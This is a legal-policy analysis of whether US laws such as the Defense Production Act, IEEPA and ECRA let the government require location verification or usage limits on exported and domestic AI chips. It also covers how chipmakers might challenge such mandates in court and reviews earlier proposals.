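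The President signed the latest extension on September 2 as part of a stopgap spending law, GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports. The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changes the Act only by replacing September 30 with December 11. In late November, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported that Congress still had to pass full-year spending bills or another stopgap by December 11. Either could include another short extension.

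Four sections of the Act do not expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains. They include the liability protection and the voluntary agreements provision, but not the priority, allocation, funding or information powers. Congress has sometimes renewed the Act retroactively after a lapse, so an expiry this month might be brief. Still, a designer would hesitate to start several years of work on a new chip to comply with an order if the law behind it was due to expire within days.

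A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would extend the Defense Production Act's expiring powers to September 30, 2031. It would also narrow Title I by letting the President use it only in response to a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of mid-August.

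The requirement of an emergency might not be much of an obstacle, because Presidents often declare national emergencies. A time limit would matter more for chips. The committee's text, as Bill Sponsor reproduces it, would stop the President from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, with a possible 180-day extension. Members filed the same limit with the House Rules Committee (2026) as an amendment in June. An allocation rule limited to about 18 months might push designers to install firmware, but it could end before a redesigned chip reached the market.

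### The three sales under the DPA

The Act adds little to the government's power over the sale to Malaysia. An independent cloud firm's commercial purchase does not obviously promote the US national defense, so the government would have trouble justifying a priority rating for it. The government could use section 705 to get the designer's sales records, but BIS can already ask for information about exports under ECRA and can put a location condition in the license.

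The same is true of the sale to China. The government might use the allocation power to keep the chips at home, as FEMA did with masks, but it can already refuse an export license. If a defense order or a Title III contract led the designer to build a security feature into all its chips, those sold to both countries would contain the hardware. BIS would still need its export powers to make sure anyone used it.

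The Act matters most for the data center in Texas, because it is the only law considered here that clearly applies to domestic production. If the chips are for defense work, the government can probably use a rated order to require location verification, at least where the firmware already exists. The government would have little reason to order a usage limit, because that would make the chips less useful to it.

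If the data center is an ordinary commercial business, a rated order does not cover its chips, and an allocation rule would need findings that the smuggling problem does not support. The government could pay the designer to include the feature if the designer agreed. Otherwise, it could reliably get only regular reports on which chips the data center holds, and only while section 705 remains in force.

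## What the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would add

IEEPA would let the President ban foreign sales of chips that lack a security feature. Unlike ECRA, it also covers chip imports and the rental of US-based computers to foreign customers. Like ECRA, it gives no express power over chip design. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ended President Trump's use of IEEPA to impose tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, but its reasoning leaves room for most of the measures relevant to chips.

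### From an emergency to a rule

Under section 1701(a) of Title 50, the President must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. He then declares a national emergency and directs a department to act by issuing an executive order. For chips, that would be the Commerce Department, which would write the detailed rule. Section 1703 requires the President to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and to report to it when he acts and every six months afterward.

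A national emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, but Presidents routinely renew most emergencies. Dozens are in force, and the oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the President can veto. An IEEPA rule might therefore last long enough for a designer to develop a new chip, though any later President could drop it.

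Commerce could not attach a chip rule to just any existing emergency, because section 1701(b) lets the President use the Act's powers only against the threat he has declared and requires a new declaration for a new threat. The 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks fits chip smuggling poorly. President Biden declared a more relevant one in August 2023, when he restricted American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. A new declaration about smuggled chips would be safer and would take the President little effort.

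### Which transactions the Act covers

Section 1702 lets the President "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" foreign-exchange dealings and certain bank transfers. For other property, section 1702(a)(1)(B) grants a longer list of powers, including the power to "direct and compel". The President can apply these powers to the acquisition, holding, use, transfer, import or export of property, and to other transactions involving it, if a foreign country or national has "any interest" in the property. The person or the property must also be subject to US jurisdiction.

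A Malaysian cloud firm that contracts to buy chips presumably has an interest in them, but no foreigner has an obvious interest in a chip that an American company owns in Texas and uses only for American customers. The Act's list of covered activities also does not include designing or manufacturing.

Congress also barred the President from using the Act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or imports and exports of information and informational materials. These exceptions should not protect the sale of a chip, which is neither a communication nor informational material. They also should not block a location verification rule, since it would require chips to send signed replies rather than restrict anyone from sending them. They are a greater obstacle to rules on remote access.

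### The basis of export controls from 2001 to 2018

The EAR rested on IEEPA from August 2001 to August 2018. When the Export Administration Act, ECRA's predecessor, expired in 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency and used IEEPA to keep the regulations in force. Presidents renewed that emergency every year until Congress passed ECRA. The regulations had also rested on IEEPA during an earlier lapse from 1994 to 2000, which included the encryption rule of 1996.

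This history shows that the Act can support a full licensing system, with a control list, license conditions and controls on reexports by foreigners. The history is weaker support for a new chip requirement, because Bush was preserving regulations that Congress had previously authorized and filling a gap that Congress had left. ECRA is permanent, so no such gap exists today, and a chipmaker could argue that the President was using an emergency to avoid the limits in section 4811. That argument is not decisive, because Congress left IEEPA's power over exports in place when it passed ECRA, but the government would need a good explanation of why ECRA was not enough.

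### Banning sales of chips that lack the feature

The President could prohibit the export of any 3A090 chip that does not respond to location checks. The Act's text fits this use well, because it lists both "prohibit" and "exportation", and the foreign buyer's interest in the chip meets the foreign-interest requirement. Bullock and colleagues suggest a similar use for AI models, requiring American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad.

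BIS could write nearly the same ban under ECRA, so the gain from using IEEPA for ordinary exports is modest. The gain would be largest for countries such as Germany, where most sales now need no license. An IEEPA order could cover all those sales at once, without the findings that section 4811 calls for. The President would still have to connect sales to Germany to the declared threat, which would be harder for a usage limit than for location verification.

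IEEPA may also help with chips that are already abroad. It covers "holding" and "use", so an order could require a Malaysian firm to update the firmware on chips it already holds, without waiting for another transfer as BIS generally must under ECRA. The difficulty is jurisdiction, because both the firm and the chips are in Malaysia. Export regulations issued under IEEPA applied abroad to American goods and some foreign-made goods, but a duty to install new firmware would go further. The government could more easily act through the chip's designer, by forbidding it to service chips whose owners refused the update.

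Section 1702(a)(2) offers a less direct method. It lets the President require anyone to keep "a full record" of covered transactions, and of property in which a foreigner has or had an interest, and to report on them under oath. This goes further than the DPA's information power, because a designer required to keep a full record of where its exported chips are would probably need some kind of location check. The designer could choose which kind to use.

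IEEPA comes closest to allowing a domestic requirement through its power over imports. A Taiwanese foundry has an interest in a chip it makes at least until it transfers ownership, so the President could try to bar accelerators without location verification from entering the country, including those going to Texas. He would have to argue that chips sold in Texas feed smuggling to China, and some do. But the ban would cut off American data centers from new chips until designers complied, which is a lot of disruption to close one smuggling route. Designers might also avoid the ban by taking ownership in Taiwan before shipment or by having the chips made in the United States.

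Section 1702(a)(3) would shield companies from liability for what they do in good faith to comply with any of these orders, so a customer that had ordered chips without the feature could not easily sue over the change.

### Remote access and the cloud-customer proposal

IEEPA's main advantage over ECRA is that it can cover a rental in which no chip is transferred or moved. If a data center in Texas rents computing power to a Chinese company, the contract gives the company an interest, and the President can regulate the rental as a transaction.

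Commerce has already proposed a rule under the Act. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the department to require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, relying on the national emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers that train powerful models. The proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024, 89 FR 5698), would carry out both orders.

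Under the proposal, a provider would have to verify who its foreign customers were, keep records about them and make sure that its foreign resellers did the same. It would also have to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large AI model capable of assisting malicious cyber activity. The Secretary of Commerce could exempt some providers and could prohibit or set conditions on customers from certain foreign jurisdictions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). ("IaaS" is infrastructure as a service, the renting of computing power and storage.)

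The proposal has apparently never taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025, and there is no sign that Commerce has since finalized or withdrawn it. Trump's repeal of the Biden order in January 2025 removed the direct instruction to require reports on AI training. The customer checks are based on Trump's own order, and the emergency it relies on runs until April 1, 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). Commerce could therefore still finalize the customer checks.

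Bullock and colleagues found that the proposal had caused much less controversy than the AI reporting rules under the DPA. They suggest this is because Presidents have more freedom to act against foreigners, Trump had used IEEPA in a similar way, and both parties want to keep advanced AI from China. But the proposal regulates what providers know about their customers, so it is a precedent for controlling rentals but not for requiring a chip feature.

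The November 2026 rule has reduced the need for IEEPA, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's target as data centers "in third countries". IEEPA could also cover data centers in the United States and rentals below the rule's threshold.

An order on rentals could include a usage limit, such as a cap on how many linked chips a Chinese customer may use at once. As under the Remote Access Security Act, the provider could enforce the cap with its own software. Commerce could go further and allow foreign rentals only on chips with a secure meter. Since providers often serve foreign and American customers from the same machines, that condition might put meters into many chips in US data centers. Commerce would have to explain why the provider's own records were not enough.

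The exception for information could be an obstacle here, because cloud customers send and receive data. In 2020, federal judges blocked Commerce's IEEPA-based restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because the rules indirectly restricted informational materials. The government could distinguish computer rentals by arguing that it was regulating the paid use of a machine, whatever data the customer sent through it. That seems the better view, but a customer that rented chips to run a chatbot or make films would have a reasonable counterargument. Bullock and colleagues also consider it unsettled whether the exceptions protect sending a trained model's weights overseas.

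### The tariff decision

In 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs, including duties of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. Small businesses and 12 states challenged the tariffs. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

The government had relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the word is broad, quoting a dictionary that defines it as, among other things, "to direct by rule or restriction". But he wrote that it does not ordinarily include taxation, which the Constitution assigns to Congress. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made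 the Act partly unconstitutional.

A ban on exporting chips without location verification does not raise these problems, because it brings in no revenue and uses the listed power to prohibit. The Court described the listed powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which fits a chipmaker with foreign customers. The Court also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding narrow but significant.

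The decision does affect one argument the government would want to make for chips. In the tariff case, it argued that tariffs must be lawful because they are milder than a full ban on imports, which IEEPA allows. The Court replied that tariffs differ from the listed powers in kind, not just in degree. Unlike a tariff, a rule that allows chips with a certain feature and bans the rest is simply a narrower ban. But if the government allowed exports in return for a payment, such as the 25% it sought on H200 sales, IEEPA would not help it.

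An order telling a company how to design its chips would be more open to legal challenge. The Court reasoned that Congress would have mentioned tariffs if it had meant to include them, and a chipmaker could make the same argument about design, which Congress did mention in ECRA. The Court also gave weight to the fact that no earlier President had used IEEPA for tariffs. No President appears to have used it to order a product redesign either. The government could answer that much of the opinion depended on the special status of taxation. Even so, IEEPA's power to "direct and compel" applies to dealings in property with a foreign interest, and a chip still being designed may have no foreign buyer.

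Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for powers of great economic importance. The other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough, so no majority applied the doctrine to IEEPA.

### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Another emergency power, in section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, lets the President close or take control of some devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, if he proclaims a war or national emergency and considers it necessary for national security. The devices must emit between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and be suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Bullock and colleagues note that this wording might cover many computers used for AI, but they think the government is unlikely to use the power that way. It is unclear whether courts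 would apply section 606(c) to AI systems, such a use would be unprecedented, and servers that communicate through optical fiber may fall outside it. The power is also poorly suited to requiring chip features, because it lets the government shut down or seize a device but not order a redesign. At most, the government could threaten to close data centers whose chips lacked a feature, which would be far out of proportion to the problem.

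### The three sales under IEEPA

IEEPA does not let the President regulate how the data center in Texas uses its chips if it serves only American customers. He could try to block imports of chips without the feature, but that is the most doubtful use of the Act considered here. If the data center rents to foreigners, he can regulate those rentals, and he could probably limit how much computing power each foreign customer uses. Requiring a feature in the chips themselves would be harder to justify.

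Under IEEPA, the President could require location verification for the sale to Malaysia by banning exports of chips without it, but BIS can already make it a license condition. IEEPA would be more useful if a later administration removed the license requirement for Malaysia, or if the government wanted the same rule for Germany. The government could also use IEEPA to argue that it can require updates to chips that reached Malaysia before November 2026, though it might struggle to enforce that requirement against a firm with no American business.

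Under the Act, the President could ban the sale to China or allow it only for chips with either feature, but BIS can already do both under ECRA. The Act would make more difference if the buyer couldn't get the chips and tried to rent the same computing power from the data center in Texas.

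## How a chipmaker could challenge a mandate in court

A chipmaker would find it hard to challenge a security-feature requirement that BIS imposed under ECRA, and easier to challenge one imposed under the DPA or IEEPA. Its best claim would usually be that Congress never authorized the requirement. Claims about speech, property and privacy are weaker, and no court appears to have ruled on any of them for AI chips.

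### What a court can hear under ECRA

Companies usually sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires agencies to invite public comment on most new rules and lets courts strike down rules that exceed an agency's authority or rest on poor reasoning. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), however, functions under ECRA "shall not be subject to" the APA's main sections on agency procedure (551 and 553 to 559) or judicial review (701 to 706). A chipmaker therefore can't use the APA to challenge a mandate on the grounds that BIS skipped public comment or misjudged the cost of a feature. BIS must still hold a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, but a company gets that hearing only after BIS has accused it of a violation.

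A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that BIS violated the Constitution, because courts do not read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress made that clear (*Webster v. Doe*, 1988). It can also argue that BIS acted "ultra vires", meaning beyond its legal powers.

The second claim rarely succeeds. The leading ECRA case is *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2022. BIS had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to blacklisted buyers, and FedEx argued that BIS could not punish a courier for violations the courier did not know about. The court required FedEx to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory". An ordinary mistake in reading the statute was not enough,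 and FedEx lost.

The Supreme Court applied a similarly strict test in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), when Texas and a private business tried to block a license for storing nuclear waste. The Court said they had presented an ordinary argument about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim. It called such claims "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

This test weakens the textual arguments against a design order. In the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a spinning mill in Xinjiang challenged BIS's decision to blacklist it over forced labor. The ECRA provision on the blacklist refers to threats such as weapons and terrorism, not to human rights. The court found the authority in the catch-all, section 4813(a)(16), and refused to infer a prohibition from what Congress had left out.

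A chipmaker's best textual argument is that Congress mentioned design only in ECRA's weapons provisions. This is the same kind of inference, and though it might persuade a judge reading the statute afresh, it is not a clear prohibition. The chipmaker would also gain little from pointing out that Congress is considering a chip-security bill. The mill made that argument about another pending bill, and the court replied that a new law can settle a dispute or turn an optional power into a duty. Still, blacklisting a foreign buyer is a much more traditional export control than dictating a product's design.

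A chipmaker might avoid the strict test by arguing, as FedEx suggested, that an ultra vires act is not a function "under" ECRA, so the APA still applies. The D.C. Circuit thought this merely repackaged FedEx's main claim, and held that FedEx had forfeited the point by raising it only in a footnote. The argument would be stronger against an order covering the data center in Texas, because ECRA does not cover domestic sales.

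### Review under the DPA and IEEPA

The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from the procedural sections of the Administrative Procedure Act, but it has its own requirement of at least 30 days for public comment, with exceptions for urgent cases. It does not exempt them from the sections on judicial review, so a court could ask whether Commerce had adequately justified a rule allocating chips. Because refusing an order can be a crime, a company that received one directly would probably comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant one within days.

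IEEPA has no general exemption from the APA. A company could not use the APA to challenge an executive order itself, because the President is not an "agency" (*Franklin v. Massachusetts*, 1992), but it could challenge the Commerce rule that carried out the order. Such challenges can succeed even in national security cases. In 2021, a federal judge blocked the Defense Department from designating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, partly because the department had too little evidence.

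A company could also sue the officials enforcing an executive order, arguing that the President had no power to issue it. Lawyers disagree about how strict the test should be. In a friend-of-the-court brief, the ACLU of D.C. (2025) argues that the strict test applies only where a statute limits judicial review, and that otherwise courts should ask only whether the law authorized the action. That reading would help a chipmaker challenging an order under the DPA or IEEPA, but not under ECRA.

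### No clear authorization from Congress

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that the Court based its decision on section 706 of the APA. ECRA exempts BIS's export rules from that section, so *Loper Bright* does not directly govern challenges to them. The decision would be more useful to a chipmaker challenging a Commerce rule issued under the DPA or IEEPA.

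Even there, the government could ask for deference on other grounds. In a case about Treasury sanctions, it argued that deference under IEEPA comes from the separation of powers, not *Chevron* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The D.C. Circuit gave BIS extra deference on national security in both of its ECRA decisions. This deference may be weakening. Donohue (2026) finds that courts have become less willing to defer in areas related to national security, and Huang (2026) questions how much deference Treasury's sanctions office should still receive. But the Supreme Court kept the strict ultra vires test in *NRC v. Texas*, a year after *Loper Bright*.

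A chipmaker would also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules did not let the government cancel $430 billion in loans. This argument would be plausible against an order to redesign every AI chip sold in the United States, because the order would be unprecedented and would affect a large industry. It would not be plausible against a required location check on chips shipped to Malaysia, since the firmware costs little and BIS has long attached conditions to export licenses.

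The government would reply that the doctrine doesn't apply to foreign affairs. The tariff decision left that question open. The three justices who relied on the doctrine refused to make an exception for tariffs, but the lead opinion expressly set aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". The three dissenters would have made an exception, and the other three justices did not need the doctrine to reach their conclusion. A chipmaker therefore could not count on a majority to apply it.

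Under ECRA, the major questions doctrine also conflicts with the ultra vires test. The doctrine requires the government to show that Congress clearly authorized the mandate, while the test requires the chipmaker to show that the law clearly prohibits it. No court appears to have decided which prevails. The strict ultra vires test seems more likely to prevail, because Congress deliberately withdrew ordinary judicial review.

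Two court decisions addressed similar questions, and the government lost both. In 2003, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required digital television receivers to recognize a "broadcast flag", a code that prevents viewers from redistributing programs. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005). According to the opinion, the FCC cited no specific provision giving it authority over how consumers use a receiver after a broadcast has ended. A chipmaker could similarly argue that BIS has no specific authority over a chip already running in Texas. BIS could reply that ECRA, unlike the FCC's statute, gives it direct control over the device when someone exports it.

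In the other decision, *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. Department of Commerce* (2023), a federal appeals court in New Orleans rejected a Commerce rule that required charter fishing boats to carry GPS trackers. The fisheries statute mentioned equipment that would help with enforcement and measures that were "necessary and appropriate", but the court held that neither phrase authorized the trackers. Those phrases resemble ECRA's "measures for compliance" and its catch-all provision. In both cases, however, the challengers had ordinary judicial review, which a chipmaker would lack under ECRA.

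### Compelled or restricted speech

A chipmaker might argue that a firmware requirement violates the First Amendment by forcing it to write code. The best support for this argument comes from lawsuits over encryption exports. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring a license was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

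The government's best reply is that publishing code differs from installing firmware. Bernstein wanted people to read his program, but few people ever read the firmware a chip runs, and a chip's signature on a random number conveys no opinion. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

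No court appears to have decided whether the government can compel a company to write firmware. Apple objected to a similar demand in its 2016 dispute with the FBI, but the government withdrew its request before the judge ruled. Rozenshtein thinks forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would raise novel First Amendment questions, because it might compel the company to express values it rejects. Requiring location firmware does not raise that problem.

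The speech claim would be stronger if BIS tried to keep the feature secret. If a license condition barred the designer from publishing the firmware's source code, or barred researchers from describing its flaws, the dispute would look much more like *Bernstein*.

### Taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A takings claim would matter most if a feature disabled chips that customers had already bought. If the government ordered a designer to send an update that shut down 10,000 chips at the data center in Texas, the owner would lose the use of about $250 million of equipment.

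The owner of disabled chips would have a serious argument for compensation, particularly if the owner had done nothing wrong. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, in that case raisins. But the government would not take possession of the chips, so a court would be more likely to weigh the owner's loss and expectations against the government's purpose, under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). Owners often lose under that test. The Court also remarked in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of personal property should expect that new regulations might make their property worthless. No court appears to have ruled on a government order to disable products remotely.

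The claim is weaker in other situations. A buyer that accepted a usage limit as a license condition could hardly claim to be surprised by it. ECRA already lets the government seize smuggled chips and take ownership of them, so locking them remotely would be milder. The Malaysian cloud firm would also have to overcome a 2008 ruling in which a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the owner of a cafeteria in Uzbekistan because she had no substantial connection to the United States.

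A designer that merely lost export sales would probably have no claim either. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the government had revoked a gun importer's permits, and the court held that the company had no property right to bring the guns into the country. A successful claim normally leads to compensation, not an order stopping the policy, though the prospect of large payments might still discourage officials from disabling chips in the United States.

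### Search without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as people from unreasonable searches, so the Texas data center might object if its chips reported their location to the government. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search by attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) generally requires a warrant for long-term records of a person's phone location.

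A location check on a chip reveals little about anyone's private life, because the chip usually stays in one building. The designer would also install the feature before the sale. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), federal agents hid a radio beeper in a can of ether before a suspect bought it. The Court held that selling him the can was not a search, but that using the beeper to monitor the inside of a private house was. A data center has some claim to privacy, but a weaker one than a house.

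The fishing case supports the data center's Fourth Amendment argument, because the court faulted Commerce for failing to address that objection. The government may inspect some closely regulated industries without a warrant, but the Supreme Court has recognized only a few such industries, including liquor and firearms. AI data centers are not among them. No court appears to have ruled on location reports from computer chips.

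BIS could avoid much of the problem by leaving the location records with the chipmaker and demanding them only when it had a reason to. Under section 4820, it can issue a subpoena and must ask a district court to enforce it if the company refuses. The company would then have a chance to object, which the Supreme Court considered essential when it reviewed inspections of hotel records in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The Malaysian firm probably has no claim, because the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners' property abroad (*United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez*, 1990).

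### Why chipmakers seldom sue

Chipmakers have practical reasons to avoid court even when they have a plausible claim. A designer that sued BIS over a license condition on exports to Malaysia would still need BIS to approve its next shipment there and its sales to China. If the designer won, BIS might then refuse the license. Nvidia appears not to have sued over the costly notices it received in 2022 and 2025.

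Companies accused of violations often settle rather than contest the charges. FedEx paid $370,000 to settle one set of charges and $500,000 to settle another before it sued. In both agreements it gave up the right to challenge the settlement in court.

Companies prefer to cooperate with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rather than sue, so BIS can use a doubtful power for years without a court ruling on it. The lack of lawsuits doesn't show that the power is lawful. A company with less to lose could also suddenly bring a challenge. The mill in Xinjiang was already on the blacklist when it sued, and a data center in Texas that never exports anything does not need BIS's goodwill. A chip designer might spend years building a required feature into new chips, then see one of its customers get the requirement overturned.

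### The legal routes, from least to most exposed

Bullock and colleagues declined to estimate the odds of a successful lawsuit against any of the powers they surveyed, because those odds depend too much on how the government uses each power. The order below is similarly rough and assumes that the government wants location verification.

1. **Payments and easier export terms.** A company can turn down a DPA contract or apply for an ordinary export license, so it has little to challenge.
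2. **A condition on an export license that a sale already needs.** ECRA expressly allows conditions, and a challenger would face the strict ultra vires test.
3. **An ECRA rule against exporting chips without the feature.** BIS has the same protection in court, but a rule covering countries such as Germany would be harder to reconcile with section 4811.
4. **A DPA order for the government's own chips, using existing firmware.** The Act fits this well, although the company would have fuller access to the courts.
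5. **An IEEPA ban on exporting chips without the feature.** The power to prohibit exports is clear, but the government would have to connect the ban to a declared emergency and defend Commerce's rule under the APA.
6. **An ECRA order based on "measures for compliance" alone.** The text is doubtful, and BIS would depend heavily on the strict test to win.
7. **A DPA order for an unfamiliar chip design, or an allocation rule for commercial chips.** Both would stretch the Act, and a court could review them in the ordinary way.
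8. **An ECRA or IEEPA order to build the feature into chips for American customers.** Neither law covers purely domestic sales, and the major questions doctrine would be at its strongest.

A usage limit would be more vulnerable than location verification to most of these challenges. It burdens honest customers more, which makes it harder to justify as necessary, and it could lead to property claims if the government applied it to chips already in use.

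## Where analysts in 2023 and 2024 said Congress would have to act

Most analysts who proposed controls on AI chips in 2023 and 2024 thought the executive branch could start without Congress, but few examined whether it had the legal power. Bullock and colleagues examined this in a July 2024 survey and concluded that a complete system for tracking and licensing AI hardware, and the models built with it, would almost certainly need new legislation.

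Five other analyses dealt mainly with what controls would achieve and how they would work. Two came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) proposed a register of exported chips, and *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, 2024) made the technical case for using timed replies to check where a chip is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that cloud companies identify their largest customers. The other two were CNAS papers on chip security features, published in January and December 2024. The recommendations in all five were mostly for officials or companies, and none rested on a close reading of the statutes, so the papers are weak evidence that existing law was enough.

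| Task | Who relied on existing powers or voluntary action | Who saw a need for new law | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | IAPS (voluntary action); CNAS (export incentives) | No one | Nvidia announced its own requirement in 2026 |
| A register of chips | Grunewald and Aird, for exports | Bullock and colleagues, for complete tracking | BIS now requires reports on some sales |
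| Usage limits | CNAS, through export licensing | No one specifically | Commerce withdrew a draft rule in March 2026 |
| Duties on domestic sales | Bullock and colleagues, in part | Bullock and colleagues, for a full system | Congress has not created one |
| Rules for cloud use | Egan and Heim | CNAS pointed to a pending bill | BIS closed part of the gap in November 2026 |

### The July 2024 survey

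Bullock and colleagues asked whether the government could run what they called "AI Oversight" without a new statute, and their short answer was "no". They used the term to mean tracking and licensing both the hardware used to make the most advanced AI systems and the creation of those systems, and licensing the systems' release.

The long answer covered eleven groups of laws, starting with the most useful. It included even powers that officials were unlikely to use or that would face serious legal challenges, so a law's inclusion is not a recommendation. It rated further use of the export regulations as likely and new conditions on federal funding as reasonably likely. Other laws could help only indirectly. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, for example, can recommend that the President stop a foreign investor from buying an American chip company, but this power does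 not control where the company's chips go. Presidents had blocked six deals on its advice since 2012, three of them involving companies that made chips or chipmaking equipment.

The survey gives two kinds of reason for going to Congress. The first is that every existing power leaves gaps. For example, export rules do not cover domestic sales, and a company can avoid funding conditions by turning down federal money. The second is that Congress ought to have a say in the decision. Bullock and colleagues wrote that governments do not typically create a licensing program for a transformative technology "by executive fiat without any congressional input", and in the vast majority of cases should not. This objection would apply even if a President's lawyers could find legal authority for every part of the program.

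The objection is persuasive against an order to redesign every AI chip sold in the United States. It is much weaker against requiring a location check on chips exported to Malaysia, because Congress has already told Commerce to license exports and allowed it to attach conditions to those licenses.

The survey's conclusion also concerns the system as a whole, so it does not show that each part needs a new law or that only Congress can require location verification. Its discussion of hardware focuses on tracking chips and licensing their sale, not on how companies design them.

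They warned that substantial legislation might be years away, and Congress has still not created such a system. Meanwhile, the executive measures proved easy to reverse. The survey listed the DPA's information power as already in use for AI, but six months later President Trump rescinded the order that use was based on. Chip designers have to plan over several years, so this is a practical argument for a statute, though the survey did not need to make it.

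### Location checks on exported chips

Brass and Aarne largely avoided the legal question by asking chip designers to act voluntarily, since a company needs no statute to add software to its own product. They estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and suggested trying it first on chips at high risk of diversion.

The question arises again when a chip fails a check. IAPS lists possible responses ranging from an investigation to "region locking", which disables a chip or slows its connections if nobody can verify its location. The paper does not go into the details of region locking, but its technical findings matter for the law. To prove that it is within 1,000 km of a server, a chip must reply within 10 milliseconds if the verifier assumes that signals travel through fiber, or within about 6.7 milliseconds if the verifier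 assumes that they travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no cheater can exceed. Brass and Aarne's trials with real network timings suggested that under the stricter assumption, chips that are within range might fail more than half the time.

BIS could easily defend a rule under which a failed check leads to an inquiry. A rule requiring the chip to shut down automatically after a failed check would be much harder to reconcile with section 4811 of ECRA, at least until the checks became more reliable.

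In December 2024, CNAS said chipmakers could implement country-level location verification immediately. Its three recommendations were research funding, easier export terms and better technical standards, none of which would impose a requirement on companies. The more ambitious January paper called for the White House to issue an executive order creating a working group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to get security features built into all export-controlled data-center AI chips. It also discussed what could happen once the features "have been mandated", but did not name a law that would support the mandate.

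An executive order can set up a working group and tell agencies what to work on, but it can bind Nvidia only if a statute or the Constitution gives the President that power. CNAS's plan would therefore have produced a standard that Commerce could require companies to follow only under ECRA or some other law. Another of CNAS's January proposals fits ECRA well: Commerce would grant licenses for different countries according to the chip's security features.

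Tao Burga, whom CNAS (2024) lists as one of the December paper's three authors, supplied the missing legal argument later, in his Playbook proposal. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, which is close to what Brass and Aarne had asked for and supports their view that the software was feasible. But the announcement came about two years after their paper, and smugglers moved chips on a very large scale during that time, so it is a poor argument for relying on chipmakers to act alone.

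### A register of chips

Grunewald and Aird wanted BIS to create its register through a reporting rule. Anyone who exported or reexported an advanced AI chip, or transferred one within a foreign country, would give BIS the chip's serial number, model, user and intended address. BIS could then pick chips at random and visit them or ask their owners to mail them in.

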